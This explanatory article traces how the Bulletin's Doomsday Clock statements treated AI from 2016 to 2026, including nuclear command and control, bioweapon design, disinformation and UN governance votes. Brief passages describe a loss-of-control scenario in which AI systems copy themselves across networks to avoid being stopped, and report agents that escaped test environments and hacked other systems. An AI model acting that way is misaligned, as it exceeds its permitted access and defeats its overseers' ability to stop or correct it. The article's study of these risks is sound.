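# The Doomsday Clock and artificial intelligence

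## How the Clock is set, and how AI joined its list of threats

The Doomsday Clock is a symbolic clock on which midnight stands for a global catastrophe caused by humanity's own technology. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (the Bulletin), a nonprofit media organisation in Chicago, owns the Clock, and a board of experts resets it every January. The board set the present time, 85 seconds to midnight, on 27 January 2026, before most of that year's events in AI. It is the closest to midnight in the Clock's history. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the Bulletin's explanation of the setting, lists "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" in the same sentence as nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biotechnology. The Clock began as a warning about atomic bombs alone, and as recently as January 2021 the explanation of its time did not mention AI.

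### A magazine cover from 1947

Scientists at the University of Chicago founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945. They had helped to develop the first atomic weapons in the Manhattan Project and felt that they "could not remain aloof to the consequences of their work". The Bulletin's press release *At doom's doorstep* (2022) also lists Albert Einstein and J. Robert Oppenheimer among the founders, but the editor's notes in the statements of 2017 to 2020 credit only the Chicago scientists.

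The first issue of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in December 1945, was six pages in black and white. In 1947 the newsletter became a magazine and needed a cover. The painter Martyl Langsdorf designed a clock for it, with the hands at seven minutes to midnight. The design combined midnight, as an image of apocalypse, with the countdown to a nuclear explosion. According to National Geographic's *The atomic scientists' Doomsday Clock is now 75*, the only danger the editors had in mind was atomic bombs on the world's capitals.

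The founders also held that people had made this danger and could therefore undo it, so the Clock's hands can move back. In 1991, when the Cold War ended and the United States and Russia began deep cuts to their arsenals, the Clock moved back to 17 minutes to midnight, according to the Associated Press' *Scientists to announce "Doomsday Clock" time* (2016).

### Who moves the hands

Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's first editor, set the Clock himself for a quarter of a century after talking to advisers, as Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, explained in an interview, The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*. When he died in 1973, the job passed to a committee, a predecessor of today's Science and Security Board (the Board), whose members cover nuclear risk, climate change and new technologies. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science and Security Board*, the Board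 took its present form in 2008, when a vote split the old Board of Directors into the Board and a separate Governing Board.

The Board consults a second body, the Board of Sponsors, which owes part of its prestige to its Nobel laureates. It had seventeen in spring 2015, according to the arts magazine Cabinet (2015), then thirteen in 2020, eleven in 2022 and eight in 2026. It is hard to tell from outside how much the sponsors influence the outcome. In her letter at the front of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A new abnormal* (2019), Bronson thanked their chair, the former US defense secretary William Perry, for his views and for taking part in the conversations before the decision.

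The Board meets twice a year. For the 2020 setting, it met in Chicago in November 2019, about two months before the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published *It is 100 seconds to midnight* (2020). *It is 100 seconds to midnight* mentions an American drone strike on an Iranian general in the first days of January, so the explanation can include events that happen after the meeting.

The Board does not use a formula to set the Clock, and Bronson told The Walrus that the number does not come from feeding data into computers. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist on the Board, said in 2022 that the test was "evidence of action" rather than good intentions. In principle, the Board prefers long trends to single remarks. It wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017) that one person's statements had not historically influenced the setting,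 but cited Donald Trump's comments on nuclear weapons and climate science as part of its reason for moving the hands.

Along with the time, the Board publishes a short main statement and longer sections on each threat. The statement gives the reasons for the setting and, in recent years, has also listed what governments should do. The longer sections cover nuclear weapons, climate change, biology, and "disruptive technologies", the Board's category for AI, cyber tools, disinformation, space weapons and similar things. Up to 2022, the statement and the sections formed one continuous document, with the list for governments at the end. In 2026 the longer sections had their own pages, including the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026).

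John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor-in-chief, puts the text together, and Bronson credited him in 2019 with helping to blend differing viewpoints into one statement. Any sentence about AI in these documents is therefore one that the whole committee could accept. Where the sentence appears also matters, because the main statement gives the reasons for the Clock's time, while the longer sections cover much else.

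| Year | Time to midnight | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | first setting |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | farthest ever from midnight |
| 2015, 2016 | 3 minutes | 2 minutes closer than in 2014 |
| 2017 | 2 minutes 30 seconds | 30 seconds closer |
| 2018, 2019 | 2 minutes | 30 seconds closer |
| 2020, 2021, 2022 | 100 seconds | 20 seconds closer |
| 2023, 2024 | 90 seconds | 10 seconds closer |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | 1 second closer |
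| 2026 | 85 seconds | 4 seconds closer |

The Board now moves the Clock in smaller steps than it once did. Before 2017 it had never moved the hands by less than a full minute. In 2020 it began to count in seconds, and Bronson compared the new range to the two-minute warning in American football, after which every second matters. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Closer than ever* (2025), the Board announced a one-second move and called it "a stark signal". All the moves after 2020 add up to 15 seconds, compared with 14 minutes between the settings of 1991 and 2015, so any effect AI has had on the time in recent years falls within those 15 seconds.

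### From the bomb to "disruptive technologies"

The founders expected the atom bomb to be only the first of many dangers from what Rabinowitch called the "Pandora's box of modern science". About sixty years passed before the Board, in 2007, first considered a second danger, climate change, when setting the Clock. By 2015, the Bulletin covered threats ranging from weapons of mass destruction and climate change to emerging technologies and diseases, according to Our World's *Climate and Nuclear Arms Pushing World Closer to Doomsday*.

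Biological threats show how a threat can rise within this scheme. In 2017 they got a sentence, on gene editing and possible bioweapons, in the section on emerging technologies. They stayed in the technology section through the first year of COVID-19, which the Board judged lethal on a massive scale but not a threat to the existence of civilisation. In 2022 they got their own section, before the one on disruptive technologies, while AI still had none.

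AI belonged to a loosely defined category. The Board's headings used the term "emerging technologies" in 2017 and 2018 and "disruptive technologies" from 2019. The contents changed with the news, covering the hacking of household devices one year and hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons another. Outsiders interpreted the label differently. UChicago News (2021), the University of Chicago's news service, explained it as bio- and cybersecurity. Physics World, reporting on the same year's setting, gave artificial intelligence as its example, although AI was not in that year's statement.

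### AI in the statements before chatbots

AI was on the list by January 2016 at the latest. That year's statement named it, along with biotechnology and cyber threats, among the emerging technologies that world leaders should watch, and the main worry was robotic weaponry, according to TechRadar's *Scientists behind Doomsday Clock warn of impending Skynet future*. The headline, which refers to the machine intelligence that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, overstated the Board's warning. AI was still a marginal concern. The Bulletin's general description of the Clock from the same month, reprinted in TRANSCEND's *It Is Still 3 Minutes to Midnight* (2016), puts nuclear weapons "first and foremost" and adds climate-changing technologies, biotechnology and cybertechnology, but does not mention AI.

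The Board went further in its 2017 statement, which has a short passage on "autonomous machine systems" and gives self-driving cars as a benign example. Without good governance, the Board wrote, the risks from such systems could become existential "in coming decades", by which it meant dangerous to the whole of humanity or to modern civilisation. But it described all such threats as "limited at the current time". The only specific danger it named was lethal autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without human intervention. The words "artificial intelligence" occur only in Bronson's covering letter, which lists AI between biology and the cyber realm as a field that may one day pose challenges on the scale of nuclear power and global warming.

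The Board did not explain how an autonomous system might endanger humanity as a whole. In 2017 and in its statements over the next five years, it never raised the possibility of loss of control, in which advanced AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and nobody can stop them. It came closest in 2020, when it complained about "marginally controlled AI development", but that phrase reads more naturally as a remark about how people manage the research.

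The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018) covered AI only in the form of weapons and dropped the term "artificial intelligence", even from Bronson's letter. The Board repeated its general warning about emerging technologies and gave three examples: the hacking of internet-connected devices, weapons that make "kill" decisions without human supervision, and the misuse of synthetic biology. Its related request to governments became more specific, though. In 2017 the Board had asked countries to create institutions to deal with malign uses of new technologies, and its example was the US presidential election. In 2018 it asked for the same institutions to deal with autonomous weapons and synthetic biology in particular. Between 2017 and 2022, this was the only item in the Board's closing lists of requests that touched on AI in any form.

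The Board took a broader view once, in 2019, when it described progress in AI as rapid and "largely unmanaged". Weapons were still its first concern, but it added that AI research reached into many human activities and would have growing military, economic and social effects over the coming decades. It concluded that the international community must develop a cooperative system to bring out the benefits and reduce the harms. The Board did not specify what the system would consist of or who would run it. The list of actions at the end did not include the proposal, and its one request about technology concerned the use of information technology to undermine public trust.

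In 2020 the Board returned to military AI, writing that AI was progressing "at a frenzied pace" and that armed forces were now using it in command and control, the systems through which commanders direct their forces. Research and experience had shown that such systems were open to hacking and manipulation. The Board therefore concluded that nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems through which a state orders, uses or holds back its nuclear weapons, must stay in human hands. This is the most concrete point the Board made about AI before 2023, because it identifies a known weakness and a place where that weakness could be fatal. Yet the Board again left AI out of its closing list, in which it asked Washington and Moscow for talks on cyber warfare, missile defences, the militarisation of space and hypersonic technology.

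AI's low rank shows most clearly in the opening pages, where the Board explained why it had or had not moved the hands. AI does not appear in those explanations from 2017 to 2022. The Board attributed the 2017 move to nuclear and climate policy, Trump's remarks and interference in the US election. In 2018 it pointed mainly to North Korea's weapons programme and a breakdown of international order, and in 2020 to the decay of arms control and of the institutions that had kept older dangers in check. Throughout, the Board treated nuclear weapons and climate change as the existential threats.

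The next rank down, "threat multiplier", did not include AI either. In 2020 and 2021 the Board used the term for online disinformation, meaning something that makes other dangers worse or harder to deal with, whether or not it is a catastrophe by itself. The Board had not yet tied disinformation to AI. In 2020 it warned that deepfakes, fake recordings that pass for real ones, could cause military chaos or even help start a war, without mentioning the technology that produces them.

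The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *This is your COVID wake-up call* (2021) then left out AI and autonomous weapons, though it discussed false information about the pandemic, hypersonic missiles and biological research at length. The Bulletin's *2022 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2022), the last before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, again omitted weapons that choose their own targets, but it raised a new concern about AI. The Board reported that China had tested AI and facial recognition systems, which were supposed to read emotions, on Uyghurs in Xinjiang. It called the possible spread of such tools a threat to human rights and so to civilisation "as we know and practice it".

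Mecklin expressed concern about AI when he talked to National Geographic for the Clock's 75th anniversary, listing it with climate change and biological threats as issues that could endanger the planet. But the Board had not yet acted on that concern, and none of the thirteen requests at the end of the 2022 statement had to do with AI.

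## What the statements of 2023 to 2026 say about AI

The Board's statement of 24 January 2023 did not mention ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released eight weeks earlier. In 2024 the leading item in the statement's technology section was generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other material on request. By 2026 AI appeared in the opening paragraph, where the Board explains the Clock's setting. During these years the Board also made an argument about how AI could endanger humanity, and later dropped part of it.

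### 2023: the war in Ukraine

The Board's main statement of 2023, *Doomsday Clock: A time of unprecedented danger*, does not mention AI. The Board moved the Clock from 100 to 90 seconds to midnight "largely (though not exclusively)" because of the war in Ukraine. Russia's threats to use nuclear weapons worried it most, but it also said the invasion had hampered the response to climate change and raised the prospect of biological and chemical warfare.

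AI is also missing from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' press release, *Doomsday Clock set at 90 seconds to midnight* (2023). Under the heading "Disinformation and Disruptive Technology", the Bulletin listed election denial in the United States, Russian control of news about the war, Chinese surveillance in Xinjiang and Vladimir Putin's threat to use an anti-satellite weapon against Starlink. The closest it came to mentioning AI was a remark that the world was losing the norms and institutions it needed to deal with "advancing technologies".

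The longer section on technology does not mention AI either. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' official Russian translation, *Время беспрецедентной опасности* (2023), also discusses cyberattacks, commercial satellite images, missile-tracking sensors and armed drones. The Board judged the year's technology news to be mixed. One good sign was that the Russian cyberattacks many people expected in response to Western sanctions had either not happened or failed. On Xinjiang, the Board mentioned only surveillance technology, although a year earlier it had named AI and facial recognition there.

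Any account that attributes the 2023 move to AI is therefore mistaken, but the mistake is easy to make because others brought AI into the discussion of the announcement. Live Science's *Doomsday clock advances to 90 seconds to midnight* listed "rogue artificial intelligence" among the threats that the Clock had represented since 2007, though the Board had not mentioned this possibility in its statements of 2017 to 2022. Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk endorsed the new time on the day but gave its own reasons, which included a discussion of ChatGPT and of American export controls on advanced chips (*2023 Doomsday Clock Announcement*, 2023).

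### 2024: generative AI and an unchanged Clock

In January 2024 AI got its own heading in the main statement, which YubaNet (2024), a Californian news site, reprinted in full. The heading, "The dangers of AI", came fourth, after nuclear weapons, climate change and biology. In the longer section, which is part of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A moment of historic danger* (2024), the Board called the advance of generative AI the year's most significant development in disruptive technology.

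The Clock stayed at 90 seconds to midnight in 2024 despite a year of rapid progress in AI. The Board said humanity still faced "an unprecedented level of danger" and warned readers not to take the unchanged time as a sign that things had eased. It did not publish how much each threat had counted, so the 2024 setting does not show that the Board thought AI harmless.

Most of the Board's worries about AI that year concerned how people would use it. Language models might help individuals without the necessary know-how find, acquire and use dangerous biological agents, and AI could magnify disinformation. Authoritarian governments were already using AI, along with other information technologies and sensors, to monitor citizens and persecute dissenters. Armed forces used AI for intelligence, simulation and training, and the United States planned to deploy thousands of autonomous, non-nuclear weapons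 within two years. The Board described lethal autonomous weapons as "of particular concern".

Some of the people behind the Clock used stronger language than the agreed text. In a press release by Starkey (2024), Jerry Brown, the Bulletin's executive chair and a former governor of California, compared world leaders to the crew of the *Titanic* and listed AI with nuclear bombs, carbon emissions and dangerous pathogens. Herb Lin, a Stanford cyber policy scholar who sits on the Board, ranked AI first among potentially world-ending new technologies, according to Live Science's *Doomsday Clock hovers at 90 seconds to midnight*.

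### 2025: targeting, weapon design and disinformation

The Board moved the Clock forward by one second in 2025 because the trends that worried it had continued and national leaders had failed to change course. The Bulletin's press release, *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (Dombovari, 2025), listed AI among the factors. The 2024 statement had given AI its own heading, but the main 2025 statement discussed it under other dangers.

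The most concrete discussion was about war. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that forces in Ukraine and the Middle East had used AI in military targeting, and asked how far governments would let machines make decisions that could kill on a vast scale. According to the longer section, Israel had reportedly used an AI-based system to create target lists in Gaza, and Russia planned to bring AI into its nuclear command and control. The head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, had said that a human would always make the final decision on nuclear use but that AI might conceivably be used in the systems that support that decision. In the press release, Lin asked how and when, "if at all", AI should have that supporting role.

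The Board's concern about biology had shifted from unskilled people misusing AI to skilled people doing so. It now feared that terrorists or states might use AI to design biological weapons for which no countermeasures exist. It also said that governments and scientists were reluctant to restrict AI in biological research for fear of missing important breakthroughs.

The Board used the phrase "potent threat multiplier" for the spread of false information and conspiracy theories, not for AI. AI made such material easier to spread and harder to detect.

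### 2026: AI in the opening paragraph

In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists blamed a "failure of leadership" for the Clock's four-second move. The Board wrote that the major powers had become more aggressive and nationalistic and were undermining the cooperation needed against a list of dangers that included AI. It called these dangers "existential risks". The Board had not named AI in its explanation of the Clock's time in any of its statements since 2017.

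The body of the statement is more modest. The Board noted that language models were increasingly used in critical processes, despite doubts about their accuracy and although they tend to "hallucinate", or present invented material as fact. It criticised the United States, Russia and China for building AI into their defence sectors, and the Trump administration for revoking an earlier executive order on AI safety. It also warned that AI could help design pathogens against which humans have no effective defence, and could make disinformation campaigns more powerful.

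In the longer section, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists separated fairly harmless military uses, such as logistics, from command and control. The Board argued that keeping a human in the loop might not be enough if that person depended too heavily on a "black-box" system, whose reasoning nobody can inspect. This is a better point than the usual demand for human control, since an officer with minutes to decide may have little to go on except the machine's advice. Other parts of the section are older, such as the Strategic Command remark, which the Board again described as recent a year after first doing so.

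The Board also became more certain about the effects of deepfakes. In 2025 it wrote that deepfakes and language models "could have" consequential effects on the information ecosystem. In 2026 it wrote that they "will have" such effects unless controls are introduced. It gave the example of President Trump, who had shared AI-generated videos promoting a fictitious medical device.

Some topics stayed in the main statement throughout, while others slipped out of it:

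| AI topic | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions about nuclear weapons | main statement | main statement | main statement |
| Biological threats | main statement (help for the unskilled) | main statement (weapon design) | main statement (pathogen design) |
| False information | main statement | main statement | main statement |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | main statement | longer section only | absent |
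| AI as an existential threat by itself | main statement (dispute reported) | longer section only ("highly speculative") | absent |

### The argument behind the lists

In all three topics that stayed, AI does its damage through something else, whether a warhead, a pathogen or a public that can no longer agree on facts. The Board explained why in the longer section of 2024, writing that any physical threat from AI "must be enabled by a link to devices" that can change the physical world.

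The Board gave the example of a nuclear launch button connected to ChatGPT. It conceded that this would certainly endanger humanity, "but the existential threat would be from nuclear weapons, not AI". It also cited a real example of such a connection, an autonomous laboratory in which robots used the output of language models to make new materials. It concluded that "bad human decisions" to put AI in charge of important physical systems could pose existential threats.

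Lin told The Hill, in *Doomsday Clock freezes at 90 seconds to midnight*, that AI could make disinformation worse, and that because of this multiplier effect "we're not going to be able to solve other hard problems", such as nuclear war and climate change. A society that cannot agree on what is happening cannot negotiate an arms treaty or manage a pandemic. On this account, AI could contribute to a catastrophe by damaging information, even if no one ever connected it to a weapon.

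Together, the statements make a serious argument, and its main strength is practical. Nuclear arsenals and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens already exist. A faulty model should not advise on a nuclear launch, whatever future AI systems will want, if anything. A government that keeps AI away from the launch decision is safer whether the danger turns out to be a software error, a hacker or a machine with aims of its own. Fewer weapons and better public health would help even if AI progress stalled, because they also reduce the danger from humans.

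The launch-button example is weaker as an account of where the danger lies, because the imagined catastrophe needs both the weapons and the faulty decision to fire them. By the same reasoning, the president's missiles would be a threat but a reckless president would not. The Board has never reasoned that way about presidents, and it cited Trump's remarks when it moved the hands in 2017. It also departed from the distinction in its main 2024 statement, where it wrote that putting AI in control of nuclear weapons could pose "a direct existential threat to humanity".

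In 2025 the Board widened the premise so that the link could run either to a device or "to decisions that humans make about that world". The wider premise is more accurate, since a system that persuades a general needs no access to the missiles, but it excludes very little. Everyone who has caused a war did so through devices or other people's decisions, and nobody concludes that people are therefore not dangerous in themselves.

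### Whether AI is a threat in its own right

In 2024 the Board reported that "some respected experts" feared existential risks from further rapid progress in AI, while others thought such fears speculative and a distraction from the harms AI was already causing. It called the question "highly contested" and did not take a side. In 2025 it adopted the sceptics' wording, calling the potential of generative systems to be an existential threat by themselves "highly speculative", though it said the dangers would grow with each generation of models. The 2026 statement omitted both the question and the premise about links. It did not discuss loss of control, even though the Board had just added AI to its list of existential risks.

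Experts who worry about loss of control make a more specific case than the Board's summary suggests. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". They argued that a system pursuing undesirable goals could win people's trust, acquire resources and influence decision-makers, and could copy itself across computer networks to avoid being stopped. They claimed that a capable enough system could itself obtain the means to do physical harm.

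"Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a *Nature* editorial from June 2023, took the opposite view. It argued that talk of extinction suited technology companies and hindered regulation of present harms. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues had made a similar case that March, in a statement against a proposed pause in AI development. The harms they cited included the exploitation of workers, the concentration of power and the damage synthetic media do to the information ecosystem.

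Gebru and Bender's group sees a polluted information ecosystem as a harm to the people living in it today. The Board agrees, but also sees it as a step towards nuclear war or an uncontrolled pandemic. The Board disagrees with Bengio and Hinton's group mainly over who would connect AI to dangerous equipment. In 2024 the Board wrote as if this could happen only through a bad human decision. If an AI system can make the connection without permission, keeping AI away from such equipment becomes a problem of computer security as well as policy, and the system's aims matter a great deal.

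### Agents that act through networks

This part of the dispute can be tested against evidence. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by operating software, can send messages, run code and use online services. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems.

The incidents do not establish the whole route to catastrophe that Bengio and Hinton's group described, because breaking into a computer is much less than controlling a weapon. But they are evidence against the view the Board gave in 2024. An agent that breaks into a system gains access that nobody decided to give it, and networked computers run many of the devices that change the physical world. AI still needs a link to those devices, but that is much less reassuring if an agent can find one. The Board has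 published no statement since January 2026, so it has not yet had an occasion to revise its view.

### What trials show about biology

The Board's claims are most specific about biology. Its 2024 worry, that language models would help people without training, is the easier one to test. Hong and colleagues tested it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly affect whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

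The result is evidence against the simplest version of the fear, that a chatbot can turn an amateur into a competent laboratory worker. Much of the difficulty of such work may lie in manual skill rather than in knowing the instructions. But a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and the models dated from mid-2025, well behind those available by the end of 2026.

More recent evidence comes from developers' own assessments. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached its risk threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. A company may treat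 a model as dangerous out of caution, so its classification is weaker evidence than a trial.

Anthropic's two thresholds roughly match the Board's two worries. In 2024 the Board was concerned about known weapons. For these, the trial's result conflicts with the company's caution, perhaps because the models had improved in between. Since 2025 the Board has warned about novel weapons. A trial with novices has little bearing on that risk, because the people most likely to design a new pathogen with AI are trained biologists.

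## What the Board asks governments to do about AI, and whether they have listened

The Board's requests about AI are modest compared with its warnings. Since 2024 it has mostly asked governments, especially those of the United States, Russia and China, to talk to each other. By December 2026 governments had talked a good deal, mainly at the United Nations. But the United States and Russia had voted against the UN's main resolutions on military AI, and China had abstained on the one about nuclear weapons.

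### The requests from 2024 to 2026

In its main 2024 statement, which YubaNet reprinted, the Board wrote that recent efforts at global governance of AI "should be expanded". It also urged the three powers to begin a serious dialogue about each of the threats it described. In the longer section, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists proposed that governments first agree on the domains in which AI needs common rules, such as military and biological uses, and then on what the rules should be and how to apply them.

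Diplomats who could not agree on rules for AI in general may agree to start with rules for a single domain, and arms control and biosecurity already have their own treaties and experts. But a general-purpose model, which can write software, brief a military officer and advise a biologist, belongs to no single domain, so its developer may fall outside every set of rules.

The main statement of 2025 has no request specific to AI. The Board asked the three powers for "good-faith discussions" about all the threats together. In the longer section, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists repeated the advice about domains and rules and called for "appropriate governance" of AI and social media, without explaining what that would involve. The Board wrote that the combined threat of AI and biological research was "now widely recognized", but a few paragraphs later, none of the five listed ways to reduce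 biological threats, which range from disease surveillance to dismantling weapons programmes, concerns AI.

The requests became more specific in 2026. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists closed the main statement with four, two of which concern AI:

- The United States, Russia and China should hold talks on "meaningful guidelines" for AI in their armed forces, "particularly in nuclear command and control systems".
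- The international community should cooperate on measures to make it less likely that anyone uses AI to create biological threats, through both international agreements and national regulation.

The Board has warned about AI-generated disinformation every year since 2024, but it made no request about it. It also did not ask for a treaty on autonomous weapons or for any check on the most powerful models before their release. The Board named no measure, forum or date in its request on biology, so almost any step would count towards meeting it. Its military request is easier to check because the Board named the countries and the systems.

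### Why a human decision may not be enough

Governments usually answer worries about AI and nuclear weapons by promising that a human will always decide whether to use the weapons. In 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists objected that this human may depend too heavily on a "black-box" system in the steps before the decision.

A decision-support system might sort through satellite and radar data, identify signals that look like missiles, estimate where they are heading and list possible responses. A president with only a few minutes to choose would then be relying on the system's assessment. If that assessment is wrong and nobody can see how the system reached it, the president's approval adds very little protection.

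The UN General Assembly described the same problem in more detail in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which covers AI in nuclear command and control. Member states expressed concern that AI could distort the conditions in which leaders make decisions and shorten the time they have to respond. They also listed the risks of malfunction, hacking, hallucinations and automation bias, the human tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) adds that false or corrupted data could "poison" such a system and lead to a hasty launch.

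None of this is unique to AI. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. An officer whose information has all passed through the same AI system might have no such independent reason to doubt it. But a good system could catch false alarms that a tired officer would miss, and the Board did not weigh that benefit. Its argument supports independent checks on what AI reports more strongly than it supports keeping AI out altogether.

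### The steps the Board welcomed

In 2024 the Board named five encouraging developments in its main statement and longer section, but called the efforts so far "only tiny steps".

The European Union's AI Act, still a proposal when the Board first mentioned it, has progressed furthest. In January 2026 the Board reported that the act was in force, but that the US government and industry lobbyists were pressing the EU to delay or weaken parts of it. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). But the act exempts systems that serve only military purposes, so it does not address the Board's main request.

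President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. It had called for strong standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which the Board considered useful, though it noted that the executive order was not legally binding. Eight days after the revocation, the Board published a statement that still listed the executive order among the hopeful signs. The Trump administration, which the Board criticised for the revocation, has since introduced some oversight of its own. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), an order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release.

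Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain in November 2023. They acknowledged that advanced AI could cause serious harm and promised to cooperate, but created no binding rules. At one of the later summits, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement.

The Political Declaration on military AI is also non-binding. The United States initiated it, and 51 states had endorsed it by the time of the 2024 statement, but neither Russia nor China joined. Its weakness now is that the United States has turned against international texts on the subject. The Board mentioned neither declaration in 2025.

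The fifth step was a UN advisory body on AI. It reported in September 2024, and in August 2025 the General Assembly set up the scientific panel and regular dialogue on AI governance that it had recommended. Agreement has since become harder. In late November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussing civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union objected. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Russia had proposed the text, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors, and that it left out military uses. The EU has the most developed AI law of any major power, so its opposition suggests that the vote reflected alliances as much as support for regulating AI.

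### Promises about nuclear weapons

The great powers came closest to doing what the Board wants more than a year before it made its specific request. On 16 November 2024, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also agreed to develop military AI prudently. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was the first time the two countries had made the statement about nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

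Sullivan said neither country had been about to hand its weapons over to AI, and called human control "a good place to start", as Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. The understanding has no means of verification and does not include Russia, which the Board says plans to bring AI into its nuclear command and control.

The wording also falls short of the Board's argument, because Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their promise would still allow an AI system to warn a president of incoming missiles, as long as the president gave the order to launch. The head of US Strategic Command had described much the same arrangement.

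Other governments have used broader language. France and Britain have promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear weapons. Biden's own October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security kept a human in the loop for both stages, according to *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024). The word "informing" matters most because it covers the stage where the Board sees the danger. But a promise of human involvement does not specify how much the human may rely on the machine.

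In resolution 80/23, the General Assembly also went beyond the final decision, demanding human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that AI would not start decisions on nuclear use by itself. The resolution passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents named by the United Nations included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from a Singaporean school of international studies, reports that none of the nuclear weapon states voted in favour, which means that China abstained.

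Four of these states had already promised human control in some form, so the vote does not show that they all want machines to launch missiles. They refused to let the Assembly tell them how to run their nuclear forces. But the states that voted for the resolution have no nuclear command to change, and the Assembly cannot compel the others. Eight weeks after the vote, the Board asked the three powers to discuss this same subject.

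### Military AI beyond nuclear weapons

The United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in November 2025. Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi also voted against the second resolution, while 166 states voted in favour. The American delegation said the text risked leading to a "global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. Klare connects the American vote with President Trump's wish to win a race for dominance in AI.

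The resolution still had an effect, because such votes do not need unanimity. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that, under the resolution, states and campaign groups met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 for the first discussion of military AI under UN auspices. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, had a mandate to write a factual summary. The meeting provided a forum for the kind of talks the Board recommends, but its mandate was to exchange views, which falls far short of setting guidelines.

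A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in 2023. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, a little over a week after the Board published its request. Waldersee (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, that about a third of the countries present endorsed the outcome at the summit, and that the United States and China did not. Several delegates said that tensions between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign. According to RSIS (2026), more than 50 countries had backed the first summit's document and more than 60 the second's, but only 40 had backed the third's by late February. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45 states, which do not include the United States, China or Russia.

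Talks on autonomous weapons have moved further, but slowly. Three Stop Killer Robots reports, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* and *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, show large majorities for further work in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text defining these weapons, a first step towards possible treaty talks.

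The decisive meeting took place in Geneva that November under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, as the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weaker text to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

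| UN vote | Subject | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, November 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 161 | 3 | 13 |
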